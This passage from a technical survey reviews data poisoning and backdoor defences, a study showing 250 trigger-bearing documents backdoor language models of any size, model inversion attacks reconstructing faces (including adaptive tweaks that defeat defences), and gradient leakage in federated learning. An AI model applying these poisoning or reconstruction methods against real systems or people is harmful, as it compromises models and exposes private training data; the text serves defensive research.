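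Averaging over the data proves the theorem that ordinary loss on the clean data is never higher than worst-case loss on the poisoned data. Adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss, and so lowers an upper bound on the clean-data loss, which the attacker wants to raise. The trainer does not need to know which images the attacker changed or see the originals.

Tao and colleagues use a simple example to explain what the model learns. An input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, whose average equals the class, and many weak features, whose averages are η times the class. Every feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If η = 0.01 and there are 10,000 weak features, the best classifier for clean data uses every feature and is correct 92.1% of the time.

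An attacker who can change each value by 2η can reverse the weak features, making their averages −η times the class. Ordinary training then gives these features weights with the wrong sign. On clean data they exactly offset the strong feature, and accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing. Adversarial training with r = 2η ignores the weak features, because a change of that size could reverse any of them, and reaches 84.1% accuracy with the strong feature alone.

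The attacker could instead exaggerate the weak features, raising their averages to 3η. A model trained in the ordinary way would then rely on them too heavily and score 89.7% on clean data. Adversarial training subtracts the attacker's possible change, which gives the weak features roughly their proper weight and returns the score to the original 92.1%.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The theorem holds only if the radius r is at least as large as the attacker's change. With a smaller radius, the clean image may lie outside the region that training searches. A larger radius keeps the guarantee but loosens the upper bound and usually reduces accuracy more.

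The ceiling also has to be low to be useful. If a model has a robust accuracy of 60% on its poisoned training data, the theorem guarantees only that it classifies at least 60% of the clean originals correctly. Even that guarantee holds only if the tester's attack found the worst change to every image.

The theorem does not cover false labels, because adversarial training keeps whatever label the attacker supplied. It also does not cover records that the attacker writes from scratch, because they have no clean original nearby.

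Most backdoor triggers break the radius condition. A 4 by 4 pixel patch covers less than 2% of a CIFAR-10 image, but it can change those pixels by far more than 8/255. The theorem also limits only average loss on clean data, which barely changes under a successful backdoor or a targeted attack that makes the model misclassify one of 10,000 test images.

An attacker might also target the model's robustness instead of its clean accuracy. A poisoned image may lie r away from the clean original, and a test-time attacker can move the original by r in the opposite direction, so the trainer would need a radius of 2r to cover both changes. In the CIFAR-10 results described earlier, doubling the radius from 8/255 roughly halved robust accuracy. Researchers have studied poisons designed for adversarially trained models, for example in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*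 (2022), so results against older poisons may not hold against an adaptive attacker.

### Both defences against a fully poisoned dataset

Fowl and colleagues compared adversarial training and DP-SGD on poisons that meet the theorem's conditions. They trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images and used PGD to push each image towards another class, with r = 8/255. A picture of a dog might gain faint features that the network associates with cats but keep the label "dog". They then trained new networks on the altered images.

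Without a defence, a new network learned the poisoned images almost perfectly but classified only 7.25% of clean test images correctly, below the 10% expected from random guessing. The network had learned to associate the hidden cat features with the label "dog", so it classified real cats as dogs.

| Training | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| Clean data, no defence | 94.56% |
| Poisoned data, no defence | 7.25% |
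| Poisoned data, DP-SGD | 24.61% |
| Poisoned data, adversarial training | 83.01% |

Adversarial training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Some of the remaining gap is probably the drop in accuracy that adversarial training usually causes even without poisoning. The model from Mądry and colleagues reached only 87.14% after adversarial training on clean data, although with a different network. The drop can be much larger on harder datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite an ImageNet network whose accuracy fell from 76.13% with ordinary training to 47.91% with adversarial training, without any poisoning.

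DP-SGD did poorly partly because the attacker had changed all 50,000 records. Its clipping limits the influence of each record, which helps when most of the others are clean. Fowl and colleagues also tried only one setting, with C = 1.0 and a noise parameter of 0.005. With so little noise, this mainly tested clipping, and other settings might have done better.

The attack depended on altering nearly all the training images. When 20% of the images were clean, an undefended network trained on the whole set reached 88.23% accuracy, slightly better than the 87.90% it reached when trained on the clean images alone. With half the images clean, it reached 92.20%. An attacker who can alter only a small part of a dataset would therefore gain very little from this method. It better suits a company that publishes its users' photographs and wants to stop others from training on them. In that case, the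 poisoning protects the data, and adversarial training is a way to get around that protection.

### Targeted attacks and backdoors

Geiping and colleagues tested the two defences on targeted attacks, which the theorem does not cover. In one experiment, the attacker changed 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16/255 so that a network's internal representations of them surrounded its representation of the target. The defender then retrained only the network's last layer. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so a difference of five percentage points is one trial.

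| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.001 | 100% | 91.26% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.01 | 85% | 69.78% |
| Adversarial training, r = 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% |
| Adversarial training, r = 16/255 | 5% | 58.98% |
| Training on simulated poisons | 10% | 88.64% |
| Removing suspicious clusters of records | 0% | 91.34% |

The DP-SGD results agree with those of Hong and colleagues for several poisons. The attacker had 500 poisoned images, and noise strong enough to make even a small difference lowered the model's accuracy by more than 20 points.

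Adversarial training worked even when its radius was half the size of the attacker's changes. One plausible reason is that small changes to an image have less effect on the internal representation of an adversarially trained network, so the attacker finds it harder to make a poison resemble the target. But the defence lowered clean accuracy by at least 14 points.

The method that Geiping and colleagues propose replaces test-time attacks with simulated poisoning. At each training step:

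1. The trainer randomly divides the batch into stand-in poisons and stand-in targets.
2. The trainer picks a false label for the targets.
3. A short poisoning attack, typically of five steps, alters the stand-in poisons so that training on them would push the targets towards the false label.
4. The trainer updates the model on both groups, using their correct labels.

The model thus learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poisons. In the table, this gave nearly the same protection as ordinary adversarial training and kept about 11 more points of clean accuracy. The attack succeeded 10% of the time when 75% of each batch was used for poisons, compared with 70% of the time when the share was 50%.

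The method was also tested on networks trained from scratch, against an attack called gradient matching, which alters training images so that their parameter gradients point in the direction that would make the model misclassify the target. Over 20 trials, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to zero, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 92.01% to 88.32% and increased training time from 16 minutes to more than four hours. The attacker knew about the defence and had trained a surrogate model with it, which makes this a more demanding test than many earlier evaluations. The defence was less effective when the attacker could poison up to 10% of the training set, but it still reduced the success rate.

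Simple filtering did better than any of these methods in the experiment shown in the table above. Geiping and colleagues explain that this setting favoured filters because so many poisons gathered around a single target. They also gave the filters the exact number of poisons, which a real defender would not know.

Backdoors were harder to stop. In another experiment, the attacker put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The patch was either a noisy checkerboard or a small Firefox logo.

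| Defence | Success with checkerboard | Success with logo | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.89% | 79.68% | about 92% |
| DP-SGD | 50.24% | 94.40% | about 69% |
| Training with random noise patches | 29.77% | 66.06% | about 92% |
| Training with patches from other images | 25.80% | 25.62% | about 91% |

DP-SGD gave some protection against the checkerboard, but the logo attack succeeded more often with DP-SGD than without it. DP-SGD also reduced accuracy by more than 20 points in both cases. One possible explanation for the logo result is that the attacker had changed thousands of images in the same way. Clipping and noise suppress unusual details in individual records, but they may leave a pattern that thousands of records share.

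Training on random noise patches worked reasonably well against a noisy trigger but poorly against a logo trigger. Patches cut from other training images worked about equally well against both. The defender didn't need to know the exact trigger, but the training patches had to resemble it in the right way. Searching for the worst possible patch, which is closer to standard adversarial training, took about six hours and barely helped, probably because such patches are hard to find.

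*Defensive Machine Learning Techniques for Countering Adversarial Attacks* (Razmi Marani, 2023) observes that researchers had proposed differential privacy as a defence against training-time attacks without thoroughly testing the best private methods in practice. The thesis also explores label differential privacy, which protects only each record's label, as a defence against backdoors. This is reasonable for attacks that use false labels, because the label connects the trigger to the attacker's chosen output.

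### Why masking input gradients does little

Many poisoning attacks, such as changing a label or adding a patch to an image, don't use gradients, so hiding gradients doesn't stop them. More elaborate attacks use input gradients, but the attacker usually computes them on a surrogate model before the defended model exists. Fowl and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the victim's architecture or training method. Poisons made with one kind of network still reduced the accuracy of five kinds to between 6% and 11%.

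The defender then trains on the poisons by following the parameter gradient, which the mask leaves intact. A defence that damaged the parameter gradient enough to stop the model from learning the poison would probably also stop it from learning much from clean data. Hong and colleagues similarly distinguish their work from defences that penalise large input gradients, which are meant to protect predictions at test time and assume clean training data.

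Masking could interfere with poisoning when the defender retrains a network that the attacker already has. In the one-poison attack described earlier, for example, the attacker uses that network's gradients to make the poison resemble the target. But an attacker who has the weights can bypass the mask with methods that work in evasion attacks, such as replacing the masked layer with a smooth function.

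Gradient masking might hinder a poisoning attacker, as one result from Geiping and colleagues shows. They tried to strengthen their attack by including the defence's own simulated poisoning while crafting the real poisons, but this masked the gradients and made the poisons harder to optimise. They did better by omitting that step and using an ordinary attack on a surrogate model trained with the defence. An attacker who controls the crafting process can usually avoid masking in this way.

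None of the experiments from Hong, Fowl, Geiping and their colleagues includes a defence that masks input gradients, so the case against masking here is based on how poisoning attacks work rather than on a measured success rate.

### 250 documents in a language model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to describe poisoning of language models as a percentage, which implied that larger models should be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to supply more poisoned documents.

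The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, some models received about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The researchers also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that number of tokens per parameter. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

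The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, a score that increases as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse output, and every model trained on 250 or more poisoned documents ended training with a rise above 200. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

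Smaller experiments supported the finding. The researchers resumed training of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% gave similar success once the model had seen the same number of poisons. The number of poisons also mattered most when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

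The formal limit from differential privacy also depends on the number of poisoned records, and at ε = 2 it offers no protection against 250 of them. If each document counts as one record, the limit is the original probability of the bad outcome multiplied by e^(2 × 250), or about 10^217. Even for an outcome that would otherwise occur once in a million training runs, the limit passes 100% with seven poisoned records. The tighter calculation for Gaussian noise also gives a limit of practically 100% for 250 records.

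The protection is slightly weaker if the unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, as it is for VaultGemma. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them would fill at least 410 sequences. If an outcome has a one-in-a-million probability without poisoning, the trainer would need an ε of about 0.02 to keep it below 1% with poisoning, ignoring δ. That is roughly one-ninetieth of VaultGemma's ε.

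DP-SGD might still stop this particular attack. Even without a defence, the models did not learn the backdoor from 100 documents, so reducing each document's influence by somewhat more than half might be enough to stop 250. But the attacker could add more. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the tightest clipping made the attacker use about five times as many poisons. At that ratio, the attacker here would need about 1,250 documents, still a tiny fraction of the public web. This comparison is speculative, because logistic regression on shopping records may be a poor guide to how a language model behaves.

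The number of poisoned documents per training step may also affect how well clipping works. Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned documents in total when many appeared in the same batch. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned text for the attack to succeed. Documents scattered through a very large dataset are automatically spread across many steps, and clipping would limit each step without reducing the number of steps.

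The theorem from Tao and colleagues does not apply to this attack, because the attacker adds new documents instead of making small changes to clean ones. Training on simulated poisons fits better, but the trainer would have to guess what kind of trigger and behaviour the attacker intends. In the image experiments, training on noise patches gave only limited protection against a logo, and a trigger in text could be any phrase.

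## Reconstructing training data from a finished model

In a model inversion attack, the attacker chooses one of a finished model's classes and uses the model to reconstruct an image of it. Unlike poisoning, this does not require access to the data before training ends.

*Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues. Their 2015 attack on face recognition used the basic search described earlier, which adjusts an image's pixels to raise the classifier's confidence. It worked on a simple classifier trained on 400 greyscale photographs, but *Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, 2019) reports that it recovered only the faces of people whose pose and position hardly varied between photographs. When other researchers tried the attack on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the resulting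 images had no recognisable content.

### Searching a generator instead of pixels

To keep the search from ending in unrecognisable images, Yuheng Zhang and colleagues restricted it in 2020 to images that a generator can produce. A generator G turns a list of numbers z, called a latent vector, into an image. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, write the general form of these attacks as

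minimise over z: −log P(y | G(z)) + λ · L_prior(z)

Here P(y | G(z)) is the probability that the target model assigns to class y for the generated image. The second term penalises implausible images, and λ sets its weight.

The usual test for defences is the Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA), which Struppek and colleagues introduced in 2022. The attacker needs the model's weights and proceeds as follows:

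1. The attacker draws many random latent vectors, generates a face from each and keeps the faces that the target model already scores highest for the chosen person.
2. For each of these, the attacker computes the input gradient, passes it back through the generator to find out how z should change, and takes a step. On face datasets this runs for 50 steps.
3. The attacker keeps the results whose high scores hold up best when the images are slightly different.

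The gradient for z is Jᵀ∇L, where ∇L is the input gradient and J is the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to z. Multiplying by Jᵀ discards any part of the input gradient that would change the image in a way the generator can't. This removes much of the fine noise that makes an adversarial example. The generator also limits the attacker to faces it can produce, so a later attack, IF-GMI, adjusts the generator's intermediate features as well.

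The generator in PPA was trained on photographs of people who do not appear in the private dataset. Its general information about faces therefore comes from public data, and the attacker needs the target model only to find out which face to generate. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) tested PPA and IF-GMI on an undefended 152-layer network trained on FaceScrub, a set of photographs of 530 celebrities. Attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigns to the right person, was 88.2% for PPA and 98.7% for IF-GMI.

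These attacks typically give a few representative images for each class. *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) contrasts them with attacks that train a second network to reconstruct an image from the classifier's output probabilities. This second kind can produce a different reconstruction for each record and needs only queries, but the attacker must have the classifier's output for that record. The reconstructions often look right to people, but classifiers fail to recognise them. One earlier attack of this kind had an attack accuracy below 2%.

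### How many reconstructions show the right person?

Attack accuracy can also badly overstate an attack's success. Ho and colleagues re-examined reconstructions from 27 combinations of attack, target model and dataset. They asked Gemini 2.0, a Google model that can interpret images, whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs of the target. In the worst case, the classifier normally used to measure attack accuracy accepted 99.49% of the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected.

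PPA reached 91.39% attack accuracy against an 18-layer network on FaceScrub, but Gemini recognised the person in only 28.37% of the reconstructed images. IF-GMI, using a generator trained on faces from artworks, scored 72.50% on attack accuracy and 1.56% on Gemini's measure. No attack reached 80% on Gemini's measure. The two measures also sometimes ranked target models differently, so errors in attack accuracy can affect comparisons between defences.

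Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to transfer. An image optimised for the target model may also score well on the evaluating classifier, because both were trained on the same photographs for the same task. To test this, they gave the evaluating classifier reconstructions that Gemini had rejected, and it still assigned 89.04% of them to the target person. For photographs of unrelated people paired with random names, the figure was 0.94%.

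That control is rather weak, because a failed reconstruction may still share a jaw or a hairline with the target, while a random stranger usually won't. Comparing with lookalikes would better separate partial resemblance from adversarial noise. Gemini also makes errors: on pairs of real photographs, it recognised the same person 93.84% of the time and wrongly matched different people 4.41% of the time. Those errors are much too small to explain a drop from 91% to 28%, unless Gemini is far less reliable on generated faces than on real ones.

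The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) recommends reporting several measures together, since no single measure establishes that an inversion succeeded. Most of the figures below are attack accuracies because most papers report little else. Attack accuracies are better for comparing attacks on one model than for estimating how many people an attacker could identify.

### Differential privacy and the warfarin study

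Researchers tested differential privacy against model inversion before they applied either to faces. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues studied dosing models for warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose depends partly on a patient's genes. They showed that an attacker with such a model and some demographic information about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers.

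They then built differentially private dosing models and tested them in simulated clinical trials. A small enough privacy budget stopped the attack, but the added noise made the recommended doses worse and raised the simulated patients' risk of stroke, bleeding and death. The researchers concluded that the private methods of the time could not both protect genetic privacy and keep the model clinically useful. The study predates DP-SGD in its current form, so its results may not apply to modern private models.

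*The Secret Revealer* (Zhang et al., 2020), which introduced the generator-based attack, reported that standard differential privacy did little to stop it. This is because the privacy guarantee covers one record, usually one photograph, but the attack recovers what all the photographs of a person have in common.

CelebA, another collection of celebrity photographs, has about 30 images of each of 1,000 people in the version that inversion researchers use. At ε = 1, changing all 30 of one person's images can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^30, or about ten trillion, a bound too loose to be useful.

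Defenders of differential privacy can fairly reply that reconstructing a face does not break the guarantee if the attacker could do it equally well after the trainer removed any single picture of that face. For many classes, this guarantee is also the protection people need. An attacker who recovers a typical beagle from a classifier of dog breeds learns what beagles look like without obtaining any particular dog's photograph.

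When the class is a person, the trainer could protect all of that person's photographs as one unit. But strong privacy at that level is incompatible with recognising the person reliably, because reliable recognition depends heavily on their data. A model trained without a person's photographs would match a new photograph of them to the right one of 530 labels about 0.2% of the time. With person-level privacy at ε = 1, and ignoring δ, training on their photographs could raise this to at most 0.5%. The limit does not reach 100% until ε is about 6.3.

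Recent research has done little to update the 2020 result. Neither the defences that Ho and colleagues re-examined nor the seven that Torp and colleagues compared use differential privacy. In *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe private methods that add noise to a model's output probabilities, and argue that random noise damages useful as well as private information.

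One defence against inversion poisons the attacker's training data. An attacker who trains an inversion network must first collect the classifier's outputs, so the defender makes small changes to them, chosen so that the network learns badly. The most probable label stays the same, and the classifier needs no retraining. This might protect a model behind an online service, but an attacker with the weights can compute the original outputs.

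### Inversion without memorisation

Differential privacy is effective against memorisation of individual records. Torp and colleagues argue that model inversion doesn't depend on memorisation, and they trained unusual networks to show it.

One experiment used a version of FaceScrub with shuffled labels, so that each "person" was a random mixture of people. A 152-layer network still learned 99.6% of the training labels, which it could do only by memorising photographs, and it labelled about 0.1% of new photographs correctly. PPA failed against this network. The distance between the reconstructions and the nearest training photograph, measured by a separate face-recognition network, rose from 0.768 to 1.249. This shows that PPA recovers features shared by the photographs of a person. The memorised photographs may still have been vulnerable, because PPA was not designed to extract individual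 records and another attack might do so.

In another experiment, the researchers blanked out 97.8% of the pixels in every image before training, keeping only positions useful for classification. PPA still had an attack accuracy of 59.2%, down from 88%. To check whether the drop came from the missing pixels or from the model being less accurate, they trained an ordinary network on whole images and stopped early. Its clean accuracy was 91.7%, close to the 91.0% of the model trained on censored images, and attack accuracy against it was 63.4%. Deleting nearly all the pixels therefore gave hardly any more protection than stopping training early.

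The attacker could fill in the missing parts because the generator had learned how faces fit together. Some theoretical privacy guarantees assume an attacker without such prior knowledge, so by their standard the deleted pixels would have been perfectly safe. The reconstruction bound for single records described earlier does account for an attacker's prior knowledge.

A further experiment, on a defence called BiDO, is less convincing. BiDO penalises a measure of statistical dependence between the input and the network's internal features. Torp and colleagues adjusted BiDO so that this measure fell from about 72 to 2 after the network's first block, yet attack accuracy was still 81.5%. However, the measure remained at about 72 after the last block, just before the final classification. The experiment shows that reducing dependence in the early layers is not enough, but gives little evidence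 about reducing it throughout the network.

### Does adversarial training make inversion easier?

An ordinary network relies on some features that people can see and on others that predict the label but are invisible to people. Adversarial training discourages the network from using the invisible ones because small perturbations can change them. If inversion recovers features that a class shares, it might therefore recover a clearer picture of each class from an adversarially trained model.

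Mejia and colleagues found evidence of this on CIFAR-10 by attacking two ordinary networks and one trained adversarially with r = 10/255. Starting from a plain grey image, a pixel search against an ordinary network took three steps to produce an image that the network classified as a bird but that did not look like one. The same search against the adversarially trained network took 1,136 steps and produced a recognisable bird. Adversarial training had removed the nearby adversarial examples where the search would otherwise have stopped.

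Two more elaborate attacks gave similar results. The first searched for coarse shapes before adding detail, which improved reconstructions from ordinary networks but barely changed those from the robust one. The second used a generator to attack an ordinary network. The generator learned to add a little noise that fooled the network, so its images mostly reflected the public data used to train the generator.

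The evidence is mostly visual. The researchers also measured the pixel distance from each reconstruction to a similar training image, which averaged 82.4 for the robust network and 97.1 for an ordinary network of the same design. But they used the target network's features to choose the similar image, and they tested only one fully trained robust model. They acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish recovering a specific image from recovering a trend in the class. In the reconstructions, lettering on trucks and planes and background details that varied within a class stayed hidden or blurred.

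Torp and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by testing whether inversion defences make models less robust. They studied three defences that are meant to reduce what a model learns about individual inputs: BiDO; MID, which penalises an estimate of the information that internal features carry about the input; and TL-DMI, which trains only the later layers on private data. At r = 0.031 almost every model had a robust accuracy of zero, so they also tested much smaller changes. They then fitted

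attack accuracy = β₀ + β₁·(clean accuracy) + β₂·A(0.0025) + β₃·A(0.0005) + β₄·A(0.00001)

where A(r) is robust accuracy under AutoAttack at radius r and the β's are fitted constants. The formula explained about 93% of the variation in PPA's attack accuracy across 18 models, and a version that keeps predictions between 0 and 1 had a comparable score of 95%. Clean accuracy added almost nothing once the formula included robust accuracy.

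The clearest example is TL-DMI, which reduced attack accuracy on the 152-layer FaceScrub network from 88.2% to 19.0%, while robust accuracy at r = 0.0005 fell from 89.9% to zero. Still, a formula with five constants fitted to 18 models can match the data closely without being a general law, and a correlation doesn't show that the loss of robustness caused the gain in privacy.

The researchers therefore reversed adversarial training. Their method, AT-AT, adds a term to the ordinary loss:

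L(x, y) + λ · min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ r of L(x + δ, y′)

The trainer picks a wrong label y′ at random, finds a tiny change δ that pushes the image towards that label, and rewards the model for accepting it. For example, if a faint pattern makes the model identify a photograph of one person as another, the model learns to rely on the pattern instead of the face. Torp and colleagues trained ten networks, half of them randomly assigned to use this reward. Average attack accuracy was 84% without the reward and 6.5% with it.

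This is much stronger evidence than the regression, because the groups differed only in how the researchers trained them. The drawback is an extreme loss of robustness. The AT-AT model in the main comparison had a clean accuracy of 93.9%, but its robust accuracy was only 11.9% at r = 0.00001. That change is about 1/400 of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, which is too small to save in such a file, but an attacker who can make larger changes will find the model very easy to fool.

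### A direct test on faces

Reversed training reduced leakage, but that doesn't mean ordinary adversarial training increases it. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer tested adversarially trained face classifiers directly. They scored the same reconstructions with two evaluation classifiers, one trained normally and one adversarially. They also strengthened PPA by changing its loss and taking larger steps.

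The table shows their results for 152-layer networks on FaceScrub. Face distance is the distance to the nearest real photograph under the most successful version of the attack, so a smaller figure means a closer likeness.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Standard PPA, ordinary evaluator | Standard PPA, robust evaluator | Strongest PPA, ordinary evaluator | Face distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 82.3% | 46.3% | 96.9% | 0.712 |
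| Adversarial, r = 0.01 | 92.8% | 67.6% | 93.4% | 84.2% | 0.758 |
| Adversarial, r = 0.031 | 89.1% | 43.0% | 90.1% | 63.2% | 0.829 |
| AT-AT | 94.1% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 1.225 |

Adversarial training appears to protect privacy when leakage is measured with the ordinary evaluator, and more of it appears to protect better, but it roughly doubles the leakage measured with the robust evaluator. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as definitive, but they suggest that the ordinary one misses visible facial structure. The robust evaluator may also be biased towards images from robust models because both rely on similar features, much as Ho and colleagues found that ordinary evaluators accept images made to satisfy ordinary models.

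The face distances do not strongly support either reading. Under standard PPA, the undefended model scored 0.806, the mildly robust model 0.758 and the more robust one 0.849. With the improved attacks, the undefended model gave the closest likenesses. The evidence that adversarial training makes models easier to invert is therefore stronger for pixel searches than for generator-based ones, perhaps because a generator already keeps the attacker away from most adversarial examples. The results in the table do not suggest that adversarial training is a reliable privacy defence.

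The same study tested whether the regression extends to other defences. With Torp and colleagues' published constants, the regression predicted leakage poorly on 32 models it had not been fitted to, scoring 0.317. Refitting it with the stronger attacks and the robust evaluator raised the score to 0.740, but a typical prediction was still off by about 16 percentage points.

The same three researchers carried out both studies, so an independent test would be valuable. The earlier paper appeared at ICLR 2026, and the later one is a preprint from October. Apart from some tests on dog images in the earlier paper, both concern face recognition, so they don't show whether the relation holds for medical records or text.

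### Defences that obstruct the search

Other defences leave the private information in the model but make the attacker's search harder. They resemble gradient masking, although they obstruct the search in several ways.

Negative label smoothing, described earlier, makes the model so confident that its scores give the search little guidance. How well this works depends on the model's pretraining. *Rank Matters* (2024) attacked networks pretrained on the general images in ImageNet, and the model's confidence in the target stayed low throughout the search. The defence was weaker when the networks were pretrained on a large set of celebrity faces. The paper suggests that a network starting from general images has to change its weights more to learn faces, which gives the smoothing more opportunity to take effect.

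RoLSS changes the network's structure by removing the skip connections from its last stage. A skip connection adds a block's input x to its output F(x), so the slope through the block is F′(x) + 1, and the added 1 makes it easier for the gradient to pass back to the image. Without the connection, the slope is just F′(x). A milder version, RoLSS-SSF, keeps the connection but multiplies the skipped input by 0.2, so the slope is F′(x) + 0.2.

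Trap-MID defends a model by planting a backdoor in it. The trainer teaches the model to output each label whenever that label's hidden pattern appears. An attacker searching for an input that scores highly as a particular person may find the pattern before a correct face, since the pattern is an easier way to get a high score.

Torp and colleagues tested all four defences on FaceScrub with two sizes of network. Their results change sharply with the network and the attack:

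| Defence | Clean accuracy, 152 layers | PPA | IF-GMI | Clean accuracy, 18 layers | PPA | IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 88.2% | 98.7% | 95.0% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Negative label smoothing | 90.6% | 16.0% | 14.7% | 92.9% | 64.9% | 93.2% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 52.2% | 95.0% | 85.8% | 97.9% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 86.9% | 34.3% | 37.3% | 95.0% | 84.9% | 97.3% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 61.8% | 92.8% | 73.5% | 91.8% |
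| Stopping training early | 91.7% | 63.4% | 88.6% | 89.0% | 62.0% | 89.7% |

Negative label smoothing appears to protect the larger network very well, but on the smaller one the IF-GMI attack succeeds 93.2% of the time. A paper that reported only one of these settings could mislead readers about how well the defence works.

Early stopping is a useful baseline because less accurate models usually leak less. On the smaller network, it reduced attack accuracy more than any of the four defences did, for both attacks, but it also reduced clean accuracy more. On the larger network, the defences did better than early stopping, but the two RoLSS models also lost seven to nine points of clean accuracy. RoLSS did not reduce accuracy on the smaller network, but it gave little protection there.

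The same problem is more obvious on CelebA. RoLSS reduced PPA's attack accuracy on the 152-layer network to 4.6%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 83.8% to 53.7%. The attack fails because the model has learned the faces poorly, which also makes the model much less useful to its owner.

### What adaptive attacks recovered

An attacker who knows that a defence obstructs the search can change the search. Smith and colleagues made two simple changes to PPA. They increased the step size tenfold and replaced the loss with either ordinary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm used for the spam filter, or a negatively smoothed version of it.

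The smoothed version uses the idea behind the defence to help the attacker. With ordinary cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the target person's logit is p − 1, where p is the model's confidence in that person. As p approaches 1, the slope approaches 0 and the search stops, even if the face is still wrong. With a smoothing factor of −0.05, the slope is approximately p − 1.05. It stays near −0.05 when the model is fully confident, so the attacker can keep refining the image.

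On the 152-layer FaceScrub networks, the better of the two modified attacks increased attack accuracy as follows:

| Defence | Standard PPA | Strongest PPA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 63.1% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 34.3% | 49.2% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |

The starting figures for the undefended model and for negative label smoothing differ from those in the previous table because the two studies did not use identical models and attacked different numbers of people. The increases are large enough that these differences hardly matter. With negative label smoothing, face distance also fell from 1.217 to 0.796, close to the 0.806 for an undefended model under standard PPA.

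Struppek and colleagues evaluated their defence more carefully than most, testing it against a higher learning rate and against cross-entropy, but they didn't test it against both together, and that combination worked. As with masked gradients in evasion attacks, a few failed variations of an attack don't show that the information is gone. Smith and colleagues plotted the gradients and found that they contained some of it, with eyes, a nose and a mouth visible even when standard PPA was failing.

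PPA can also fail against models whose trainers weren't trying to block it. MixUp, a common technique for improving accuracy, trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. On FaceScrub, MixUp reduced the accuracy of standard PPA from 82.3% to 48.8%, but the modified attack reached 90.6%. Anyone who tested only with standard PPA would have greatly overestimated the privacy that MixUp provides.

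The modified attacks were still less accurate against the defended models than against the undefended one, though some of that difference may come from the defended models' lower clean accuracy, as in the early-stopping experiment. On CelebA, attack accuracy against negative label smoothing rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. The same changes helped less with IF-GMI overall, although the modified attack still recovered significantly more from the model with negative label smoothing. Smith and colleagues tried only one increase in step size, so a better search might recover more from the models that resisted the attacks.

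## Reconstructing training data from shared updates

An attacker who has only a finished model sees the combined effect of all its training data. In federated learning, the server can see much more about individual records, because each update it receives may depend on only a few of them.

In each round of training, the server sends the current weights to a small group of clients. In the simplest version, FedSGD, each client computes the parameter gradient on one batch of its own data and returns it. In federated averaging, each client takes several training steps and returns the resulting change in its weights. The server averages these updates, counting clients with more data more heavily, and starts the next round.

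### Dividing one gradient by another

The division that recovered the spam message from its parameter gradient works for any fully connected layer, as Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues show in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (2021). Each neuron in such a layer computes y = a·x + b, where x is the input, a is the neuron's weights and b is its bias. For a loss L, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂y

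∂L/∂a = (∂L/∂y) · x

Dividing the second gradient by the first leaves x, provided that ∂L/∂b is not zero.

Suppose a client's only record is x = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), and the loss has a slope of 0.5 with respect to one neuron's output. The client sends a weight gradient of (0.1, 0.4, 0.25) and a bias gradient of 0.5, and the server divides the first by the second to recover (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). For a second neuron with a slope of −0.2, the gradients would be (−0.04, −0.16, −0.1) and −0.2, and dividing them gives the same record. The update for a layer of 500 neurons can therefore contain hundreds of copies of the record.

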